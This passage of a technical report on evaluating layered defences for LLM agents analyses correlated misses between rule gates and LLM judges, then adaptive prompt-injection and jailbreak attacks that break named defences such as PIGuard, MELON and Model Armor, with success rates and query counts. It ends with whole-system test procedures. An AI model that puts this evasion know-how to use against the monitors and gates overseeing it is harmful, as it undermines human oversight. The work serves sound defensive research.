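If any layer can block an action, an attack gets through the stack only if every layer misses it, but a single false alarm blocks a harmless action. Adding another such layer can't increase the misses on a fixed set of attacks, but it can't reduce the false alarms either.

If the layers raise false alarms independently, the stack blocks a share 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)… of harmless items, where each f is one layer's false-positive rate. Patil estimates rates between 0.5% and 3.5% for five of the CivicShield layers (the other two have rates near zero), which combine to 7.8%, slightly less than their sum of 8.0%. If the false alarms are correlated, the stack blocks fewer harmless items, because more of the alarms fall on items that another layer has also flagged.

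A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble before the system blocks anything, such as a flag from another layer or on a later message. A single false alarm is then not enough to block a harmless item, but an attack can get through if just one layer misses it. Patil simulated four of the layers with this rule. At least one layer flagged 72.9% of 716 attacks and 13.8% of 720 harmless conversations and prompts. The system blocked only 29.3% of the attacks and 2.9% of the harmless items. Patil's comparison with other products lists the 72.9% next to the 2.9%, but the first is the share of attacks flagged and the second is the share of harmless items blocked.

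The 2.9% is also an average over very different material. All the harmless items the system blocked were multi-turn conversations about government services. It blocked 14% of these conversations, which are the part of the test closest to the chatbot's intended use.

### CivicShield's assumed correlation

Patil recognises that several layers rely on interpreting the meaning of text and may therefore fail together. To allow for this, Patil adjusts the product with a factor between 0 (independence) and 1 (complete correlation). The paper calls this factor ρ as well, but it isn't the correlation coefficient, so here it is c:

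combined bypass rate = (product of all bypass rates)^(1 − c) × (bypass rate of the worst layer)^c

With c at 0.7, which Patil considers pessimistic, the paper gives a combined bypass rate of 8.2%. But an attack has to get past every layer, and Patil estimates that only 5% get past human review, so the combined rate can't be higher than 5%. The formula doesn't produce 8.2% either. If the worst layer is the one with a 30% bypass rate, the result is 4.3%. With c at 1, the formula gives 30%, which is also impossible because it is six times the rate for human review alone.

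A developer also cannot measure the correlation coefficient ρ and use it as c. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a c of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%, while a ρ of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Patil describes the factor as an estimate and calls for measurements, but the simulation already contains some evidence. Patil ran 416 harmful requests from the public HarmBench benchmark through the layers. These are requests typed by a user, not injections, but they show how much the layers overlap. The filter for meaning caught 70.9% and the anomaly detector caught 16.8%. If their misses were independent, together they would have caught 75.8%, but all the layers combined caught only 71.2%. The anomaly detector caught about 70 requests, and the filter had already caught all but one of them. The overlap is unsurprising because half of the anomaly detector's six inputs are statistics of the filter's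 own score.

### Measured correlation between rules and LLM judges

Yang (2026) measured how often gates that check an agent's proposed actions miss the same dangerous ones in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test set, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve a warning. The dangerous actions include commands that delete data, expose credentials or send out private information.

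One gate was the rule layer of AgentTrust, a security program for agents that Yang also developed. The layer compares an action's text with 174 patterns. The other four gates were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The judges received the action but not the user's request, so the study measures whether the gates detect dangerous actions. This is easier than deciding whether the user wanted a salary spreadsheet sent to a plausible business partner.

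The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and they did so 1.3% of the time (7 of 560). Haiku also missed 10.5%, so the expected rate for Haiku and Opus together is 1.1%. They both missed 5.2% of the actions (29 of 560), almost five times as many as expected. Solving the equation for ρ gives a correlation of about −0.02 between the rules and Opus and 0.43 between the two judges.

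With c at 0.43, Patil's formula would give a joint miss rate of 2.9% for the two judges, little more than half the measured 5.2%. c would have to be 0.68 to match the measured rate. A developer could find that value only by measuring the joint misses, which would make the formula unnecessary.

These figures count an action as caught if a gate escalated it to a person. When Yang counted escalations as misses instead, the correlations for the six pairs of judges were between 0.33 and 0.60, all statistically significant. The correlations for the four pairs made up of rules and a judge were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was significant.

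Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang also ran a judge from DeepSeek on 431 of the 560 actions. With escalations counted as misses, its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, and 0.06 with those of the rules. A developer who adds a second judge from another company should still expect the two to miss many of the same actions.

Shared difficulty is one plausible reason for the overlap, but Yang couldn't determine how much it explains. Estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on which other gates are used to measure difficulty and how escalations are counted. In Yang's tests, disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than other dangerous commands did, though the number of cases was small.

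In the same data, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions. They both flagged six of the same actions, so using both gates would affect 28 harmless actions, compared with 34 if there had been no overlap.

### How many layers two judges are worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each missed the same share of attacks:

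layer count = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Haiku and Opus each missed 10.54% of attacks, so g is 0.1054. Their joint miss rate was 0.0518, so the two judges are equivalent to about ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the layer count is 2.06.

If one layer's misses are all among the other's, the second layer adds nothing, and one might expect a count of 1. But this is true only if both have the same miss rate. In general, the lowest possible count, or floor, is

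floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, the floor is 1.06, so their count of 2.06 is meaningful. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. The floor for this list and a judge is between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pair would count as nearly two layers even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed.

The table shows the results for several stacks under both ways of counting escalations. The floor is in brackets after each layer count.

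| Stack | Missed by all, escalations caught | Layer count (floor) | Missed by all, escalations missed | Layer count (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) | 35 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 (1.12) | 53 | 1.22 (1.15) |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 27 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 (1.61) | 19 | 1.65 (1.13) |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 (1.36) | 10 | 1.88 (1.08) |
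| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 1.94 (1.06) | 14 | 1.86 (1.01) |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) | 7 | 2.09 (1.06) |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.25 (1.69) | 2 | 2.77 (1.14) |

If escalations count as misses, the rules and Opus let through 7 dangerous actions, compared to 19 for all four judges together. But a higher layer count doesn't always mean a safer stack. If escalations count as caught, the rules and GPT-5.5 have a lower layer count than the rules and Opus, even though the pair with GPT-5.5 lets through only 2 actions instead of 7. A developer should choose between stacks by their joint miss rates and false alarms. The layer count helps explain why adding a good layer made little difference.

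### A better solo score that didn't improve the stack

The three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 actions when escalations counted as misses. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced this to 19, while adding the rules reduced it to 4, even though the rules alone missed more of the actions (13.9%) than GPT-5.5 alone (9.8%).

Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Yang tested the rule layer with every possible set of three judges, and the pack never caught an action that the stack had been missing. Nearly all of the pack's new catches were in one part of the test set, and all four judges had already caught those. By contrast, the list of 50 patterns had a miss rate of 85.7% but caught two or three additional actions for each set of three judges. Yang tested only one pack, so other rules might well add something. But this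 example shows that a developer can report a 20% improvement in a layer's miss rate when the stack is no more secure than before.

A layer also needs to catch attacks reliably, even if its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. The rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the test set's three collections, but Yang had tuned the rules on one of these, and the project team had added rules to close gaps exposed by the other. The third collection covers areas such as cloud credentials and databases, which the default rules were not written to cover. The rules missed 52.9% (46 of 87) of the dangerous actions there. Even if those misses are independent of a judge's, the rules let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

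### How to count an escalation

Each gate could answer allow, warn, block or review, where review passes the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 chose review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the rules for 3, and the other judges for between 2 and 17. Yang found that five conclusions changed when these answers counted as misses instead of catches:

- GPT-5.5's own miss rate rose from 1.4%, by far the lowest, to 9.8%.
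- Its correlations with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33.
- The number of additional dangerous actions it caught when added to the three Claude judges fell from 21 to 13.
- The higher layer counts of pairs that included it, which had suggested a benefit from mixing companies, moved about halfway back to those of the other judge pairs.
- In one collection, stacks of rules and a judge were significantly better than two-judge stacks in all 12 comparisons instead of 6.

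GPT-5.5 scored better each time when escalations counted as catches. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reports both scores, which is a sensible minimum. A developer who knows how often reviewers refuse dangerous actions can do better by using that rate. If reviewers refused 13.6% of the escalated actions, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, GPT-5.5 would in effect miss about 8.7%, which is much closer to the stricter score.

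In a product that runs unattended, the outcome of an escalation depends on what the system does when nobody answers. If it refuses the action, the escalation works as a block, but escalating a harmless action must then count as a false alarm.

### Why this doesn't establish independence

The rules and Opus both missed the same seven actions. With so few, the true joint miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the rate predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. So although no correlation was detected, the two layers' misses may still be correlated.

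Yang also ran a test to establish independence, which required evidence that a miss by one gate changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge passed, and three of them had too little data to pass even if the estimated association had been exactly zero. All four passed a looser test, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were clearly correlated, so Yang rejected that test.

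The rules' and judges' misses overlapped more on another team's data. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. With escalations counted as misses, the rules missed 431 scripts and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap in misses and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with between 0.86 and 1.10 on Yang's own test set. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, so a judge was still better paired with the rules than with another judge, although the rules' misses were far from independent of the judges'.

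In each of the repeated measurements, the misses of two judges overlapped much more than those of a judge and the rules, but the individual miss rates were less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another with different instructions. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5, and in 36 of these only the log of model names showed the change. The study therefore supports combining different kinds of gate more strongly than it supports any particular joint miss rate. The only effective kinds it tested were text patterns and general-purpose chat models, so it doesn't show whether permission limits or specially trained classifiers would miss the same attacks.

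No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous command that matches none of them, which would leave only the judge to stop it. Correlations measured against adaptive attackers may therefore be quite different. The joint miss rate is also calculated as if each attack were a fresh draw from the test set, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that intruders who have found a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. An attacker who discovered one of the seven actions that got past both the rules and Opus could keep using it, and the 1.3% would then be a poor estimate of how often that attacker succeeds.

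## Attackers who adapt and try again

An attacker whose injection fails can rewrite it and try again. Most of the miss rates so far come from static attacks, which testers chose before seeing how the defence would respond. Such a rate is an average over a set of attacks, so it depends on how many of each type the tester included as well as on which ones the defence stops. An adaptive attacker learns which types get through and sends only those.

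A defence's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks text a language model considers improbable. At one fixed threshold, it blocked all of 100 harmful requests that ended in a machine-generated string, and none of 100 requests that an automated search had rewritten in fluent English. A probe on the model's activations blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their original wording and none of the fluent versions. A test set with equal numbers of fluent requests and requests ending in machine-generated strings would have given the filter a miss rate of 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of attack.

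### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences, choosing a method of attack to suit each one. Most of the defences had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations, but in these tests most had ASRs above 90%.

The attackers had many chances to break the defences. An automated search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning had 32 sessions of five tries each. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

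Nasr and colleagues ran the automated search in 80 AgentDojo scenarios against the seven defences that can be added to any agent. Four are detectors, including Google's commercial Model Armor. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls both times. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed "important message" attack with the search.

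| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
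| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better:

- MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Its developers reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search reached 96%.
- Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading the text. Its developers reported almost no misses, but the adaptive attack got past it every time.
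- StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data. The attack succeeded in every case, although the goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase.
- RPO and Circuit Breakers protect chat models against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain a harmful answer. The attacks reached 98% and 100%.

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so any product tested against it on this model would have scored perfectly. The search succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios. PIGuard reduced that to 49%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%.

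The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences. The fixed attack got one attempt per scenario, while the search counted as successful if any of up to 800 queries worked, so part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. The search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending a calendar invitation would not see. Nasr and colleagues justify this by the convention in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes.

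A developer estimating how often an agent will be compromised needs to know how much effort an attack takes, and it was often small. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 14 queries with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The hardest combination in the table, MELON on GPT-5 Mini, took a median of 110.

Human participants did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. An organisation that tests only with the kind of automated search available in 2025 will therefore probably overestimate its security.

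### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack may show only that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, tried an existing adaptive attack on its models. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper excludes these runs from its results rather than reporting an ASR of zero, and describes robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question.

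*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an LLM that rewrote each injection for only six rounds and learned only how often each version had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% under AgentDojo's fixed attack to 28.0%. The rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from tool outputs.

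Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, had an ASR of 7.7% under the adaptive attack. Progent's developers had reported about 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The models and attacks differ, so the higher figure doesn't contradict the lower ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most.

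This is unsurprising, since limits on actions don't depend on an attack's wording. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast with secrets hidden in a model's instructions. An LLM attacker revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. But the test covered only leaks in replies, and developers can write such checks only for information that code can recognise. A salary figure the agent rounded or described in words would be harder to catch than a password.

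### Success within k attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 8%, ten attempts succeed 1 − 0.92^10 of the time, or about 57%. Fifty attempts succeed 98% of the time.

But an ASR of 8% usually comes from many different targets, such as the pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, and some are easier than others. If each attempt on target i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share of n targets that fall within k attempts is the average of the separate results:

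(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

The table shows three invented sets of targets. All have an ASR of 8% on a single attempt.

| Attempts per target | Every target at 8% | 20% of targets at 40%, the rest at 0% | 20% of targets at 36%, the rest at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 20% | 27% |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | 52% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 20% | 71% |

When most targets are immune, the success rate levels off at 20% because the attacker has already compromised every vulnerable target. If the harder targets have even a 1% chance of being compromised on each attempt, the rate keeps climbing, though far more slowly than if all targets were equally difficult. For a given average p, unequal difficulty can only lower the share of targets compromised within k attempts. A developer who knows only the 8% average can't tell which column applies, so the success rate after ten attempts could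 be 20% or 57%.

Attack success varies between real targets. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user lets outside content decide. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified everything, such as a new postal address, and in 54% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

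Both formulas also assume the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. But that chance falls if the attacker keeps resending text the detector has already flagged, and rises if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Google's models with all defences outside the model switched off. Groups of attacking agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Against Gemini 4 Argon, a recent model, the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

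A success rate of 13% after 150 attempts would imply about 26% after 320 if every scenario were equally difficult and the attempts were independent. The measured 34% is higher, possibly because the attackers shared what they had learned, although a difference of eight scenarios could also be chance. For the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate was 66% after 150 attempts. The same calculation gives 90% after 320, which is what Kurakin and colleagues measured. The success rate shows no sign of levelling off in either case, but that could be because the attackers' learning made up for the remaining scenarios being harder.

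The results also depend on how strong the attacker is, not just on how many attempts it gets. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't break Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A stronger attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded in 13 scenarios, so a developer who had tested only with Gemini 3.8 Flash might have wrongly called the model immune.

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows that success rates per attempt can be misleading. In one scenario with MELON and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, but participants still beat the challenge. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 170 tries. The rates also depend on who is submitting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when Prompt Guard was in place and only 9.3% when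 the model was undefended. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill or effort.

### When an attacker can retry

Ma and colleagues assume that attackers can see their successes but not their failures. An attacker who sends a calendar invitation notices if the salary spreadsheet arrives. If it doesn't, the attacker can't tell whether a detector removed the invitation, the model ignored it, or the user never asked about that day. Similarly, an attacker who wants to redirect payments can count the payments received but not the failed attempts. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, each planted text also meets several user requests, just as a hotel review reaches every agent that reads the page. The attacker can then compare two versions of the text by how many successes each produces.

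Retries are realistic when the attacker can reach many agents or can easily write to one agent repeatedly. They are also realistic when the attacker can buy the same product, rehearse on their own account with full feedback, and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's logs would show one attempt, but the k in the formula should include all the rehearsals. Rehearsal is less useful against a company with its own rules about recipients and data, since the attacker's copy of the product won't have those rules.

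If an attacker sends the same invitation to 1,000 people who all use the same detector, the attempts are not independent, because the detector will probably either flag every copy or let them all reach the model. The average number of compromises may be the same as with 1,000 different texts, but the result is much more likely to be either no compromises or a very large number of them.

A failed attempt can also end the attack. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker permanently blocked with probability c, and otherwise has no effect. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are blocked will succeed with probability p / (p + c). With p at 8% and c at 50%, this is 14%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. With c at 1%, it is 89%. Even a detector that misses many attacks can limit retries if someone acts on its alerts. But blocking works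 only if the attacker can't return with a new email address, and an attacker who has rehearsed elsewhere may not need a second attempt.

### Seven safeguards around a chat model

Adaptive attackers also make it harder to measure whether layers fail together. If an attacker writes a new text for each layer, the layers no longer judge the same attacks, and the joint miss rate from separate tests is undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers often confuse:

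| Quantity | What the attacker does | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Writes a separate prompt for each layer | Whether the attacker can reach the same goal past each layer |
| Shared inputs | Sends the same prompt to each layer | Whether that prompt gets past both layers in a pair |
| Assembled stack | Attacks all the layers at once | Whether the attack succeeds |

The shared-input test is the only test that measures the joint miss rate in the earlier equation. To measure what a persistent attacker would achieve, testers have to attack the full set of defences working together.

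The experiment used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two chat models from 2023. The attacks were jailbreaks. The user typed one of 100 harmful requests, and the attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer. The models did not use tools or read text from third parties, so the success rates don't measure how often agents are compromised. The experiment is useful here because it compares testing each layer separately with attacking the whole stack.

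The seven safeguards were the filter for improbable text, a check for unusual characters and words, two probes, a guard model (a separate LLM that classifies requests and answers), a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and an aggregator that ran several altered copies of each request and took a majority vote.

With no safeguards, the main attack succeeded on Vicuna 74% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked each safeguard separately, and the attack tended to achieve the same goals against different safeguards. Much of this correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in the way, so it is not by itself evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. Leaving out the guard model, the correlation between any two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65. Repeated runs on Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation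 of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, well within the measurement error.

Alotaibi and Ahmed next ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786. Four of the seven safeguards blocked between 0 and 30, and otherwise returned the unprotected model's answer. The correlation between two of these four was 1, but only because neither did anything. A tester can spot this by also running the prompts without any safeguard.

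Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how often an attack would succeed against the combined safeguards by counting the goals that the attacker had reached against every safeguard when each was tested alone. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the estimate was 47%, but the measured success rate against all six together was 57%. The strongest of the six had let through 65% on its own, so combining them lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points rather than the estimated 18. With the guard model included, the estimate was 1.7% and the measured rate was 2.3%, but there were too few successes to tell the two rates apart.

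The measured rates for the four pairs they tested were also above the estimates, by 7 to 9 percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but the randomness of the attack could also explain a gap of this size. If two runs with no safeguard each succeed 74% of the time and have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67% of the goals. The estimate for two safeguards that do nothing would therefore be 67%, which is 7 points below the actual rate of 74%. Whatever the cause, a developer who combined separate adaptive tests in this way would have overstated the protection.

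### A guard model that met a different attacker

Against the main attack, the guard model was the only safeguard that looked worth having, reducing the success rate from 74% to 3%. It did much less against Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack, in which another LLM rewrote its own prompts. This attack tested a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared to 720 for the main attack. It succeeded 22% of the time on the unprotected model and 19% of the time with the guard model in place.

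The same safeguard therefore appears to stop nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on the attack. A real attacker could try both attacks. At least one succeeded in 76% of the 300 cases without safeguards and in 21% with the guard model. The guard model is still valuable by that measure, but it lets through seven times as many attacks as the original test suggested, and a third method might raise the success rate again.

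The safeguards also interfered with harmless requests more than separate tests had indicated. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 went unanswered in at least one of the seven set-ups with a single safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. Random variation in the attack can't explain these refusals because there was no attack, and the count of 83 was the same in all three repetitions.

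This is probably because some safeguards change the input to others. The system prompt and the aggregator both alter how the model generates its answer, so together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. The earlier formula for combining false-positive rates assumes that each layer classifies a harmless item the same way whether or not the other layers are present. That is reasonable for two detectors that check the same email, but not when one layer rewrites the email before another processes it.

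Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite *STACK*, by McKenzie and colleagues (2026), as an example of successful attacks staged against whole safeguard pipelines. Their own experiment included neither an action gate nor permission limits, so it can't show how much an adaptive attacker would gain against a stack like the calendar assistant's.

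## How to run and score a test of the whole system

Testing the seven safeguards around Vicuna separately gave misleading results about the whole system, so a developer has to attack the system with all its safeguards in place and also check how much work the agent still gets done.

### A procedure another team could repeat

1. Describe the attacker: where they can place text, what they know about the defences, what feedback they get, and how many attempts they have at each target.
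2. Deploy the stack that users will get, with the layers in the same order and the same thresholds, permissions and time limits.
3. Run the same user tasks with and without an attack.
4. Judge success by the final state of the mailbox, calendar, files and outgoing traffic, not by the agent's reply.
5. For every attack, record the last stage it reached.

For the calendar assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can send each user ten invitations, has practised the attack on their own account, and knows that an attack has worked only when they receive the salary spreadsheet.

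*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which only estimates survival in a wider population of patients. In a security test, the description of the attacker defines the wider population, so it has to cover what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under.

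Small deployment settings can change a test's result. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of guards built at Oracle for applications with one or more agents. In "shadow mode", the guards log what they would have blocked but let everything through. The checks can also have a time limit, and if it expires, the action goes ahead. A tester who used an idle server might therefore record blocks that wouldn't happen in a busy product.

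*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing systems of several agents, pairs every attacked condition with an unattacked one in an identical set-up. It scores each agent 0 if it refused, 0.5 if it planned steps towards the attacker's goal without taking them, and 1 if it carried out harmful actions. Only a 1 counts towards the ASR. A test of a full stack needs finer categories, such as those Han used, to distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by the gate.

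### Full runs and replayed traces

Full runs are slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer to record what an agent read and did, then feed the recording to a new detector or gate. Replays are good for comparing layers because every layer is tested on the same items, as the joint miss rate requires. The developer can also try another threshold without a new full run.

However, a recorded agent can't react to the new layer. In coding tests by Hagag and colleagues, an LLM monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and their completion rate didn't measurably change. Someone who only replayed recordings would have missed those retries and might have concluded that the monitor ruined more than a quarter of the agents' work. A hijacked agent can also try again after a block, so a replay can overstate security by counting the first blocked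 call as the end of the attack.

Replays are even less suitable for layers that alter what the model reads. If a layer deletes a sentence or adds a warning, the recorded actions no longer show what the model would do next. Replays are useful for choosing thresholds and discarding weak layers, but the ASR should come from full runs.

### What a layer adds alone and in the stack

In an ablation, a developer switches off parts of a system to see what each contributes. For a stack, this means measuring the ASR with no defences, with each layer alone, with only one layer removed (repeated for each layer), and with every layer on. A layer's solo value is how much it lowers the ASR as the only defence. Its marginal value is how much the ASR rises when the developer removes it from the full stack.

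The table shows an invented example with 100 attacks. Without defences 40 succeed, and with all three layers 5 succeed.

| Layer | Successes with only this layer | Solo value | Successes with only this layer missing | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 16 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Detector B | 18 | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Action gate | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The gate has the lowest solo value but by far the highest marginal value, because the two detectors catch nearly the same attacks. Removing either detector allows at most one more success, but the detectors are still useful, because removing both leaves only the gate and raises successes from 5 to 20. A developer should remove one layer and repeat the ablation before considering removing another.

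Adaptive attackers need to start over against each version of the stack. Attacks tuned against the full stack may work poorly against a stack without the detector, and reusing them there would make the detector look less valuable than it is.

Kachuee and colleagues published a complete ablation of their three layers. A-Guard uses an LLM to look for injections in user messages and tool results, and to check whether the user's request supports an action. The semantic checks use an LLM to compare messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role. The deterministic checks are ordinary code that enforces permitted routes, message formats and capabilities. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the overall attack success rate on six benchmarks fell from 27.1% with no layers to 4.8% with all three.

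| Layer | ASR with only this layer | Solo value (points) | ASR with only this layer missing | Marginal value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Guard | 7.8% | 19.3 | 22.0% | 17.2 |
| Semantic checks | 21.7% | 5.4 | 7.7% | 2.9 |
| Deterministic checks | 26.4% | 0.7 | 5.1% | 0.3 |

Adding the deterministic checks to the semantic checks made too little difference to distinguish from chance. The ASR rose by 0.3 points, from 21.7% to 22.0%, presumably because the agents behaved slightly differently in each run. The benchmarks may also contain few attacks that the deterministic checks could stop, so removing these checks could still help an attacker.

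Averages over several benchmarks can hide a large overlap between layers. On AgentLeak, which tests whether agents reveal private data, A-Guard alone lowered the ASR from 23.1% to 10.2%, but removing it from the full stack left the ASR unchanged at 5.0%. On another benchmark, ACIArena, A-Guard alone lowered the ASR only from 24.0% to 23.8%, while the semantic checks alone lowered it to 12.0%.

The overall figures also depend on how many attacks each benchmark contributes. OverThink supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks, which succeed by making the agent use at least twice as many reasoning tokens. This wastes money, which is very different from leaking a file. A-Guard stopped all of these attacks, and the other layers stopped essentially none. Without OverThink, the ASR is 23.0% with no defences and 7.5% with all three layers, and A-Guard's marginal value falls from 17.2 points to 7.7. The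 stack still helps a lot, but the figures without OverThink are more relevant to a developer worried about leaks and unauthorised actions.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p, and that n independent attacks all fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

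The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean trials, the test can show only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios were independent and typical of the attacks that matter.

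When some attacks succeed, the usual textbook interval works badly for small samples or rates near zero. With no successes, it has a width of zero, as if the tester were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If a share q of n attacks succeeds, its limits are

(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

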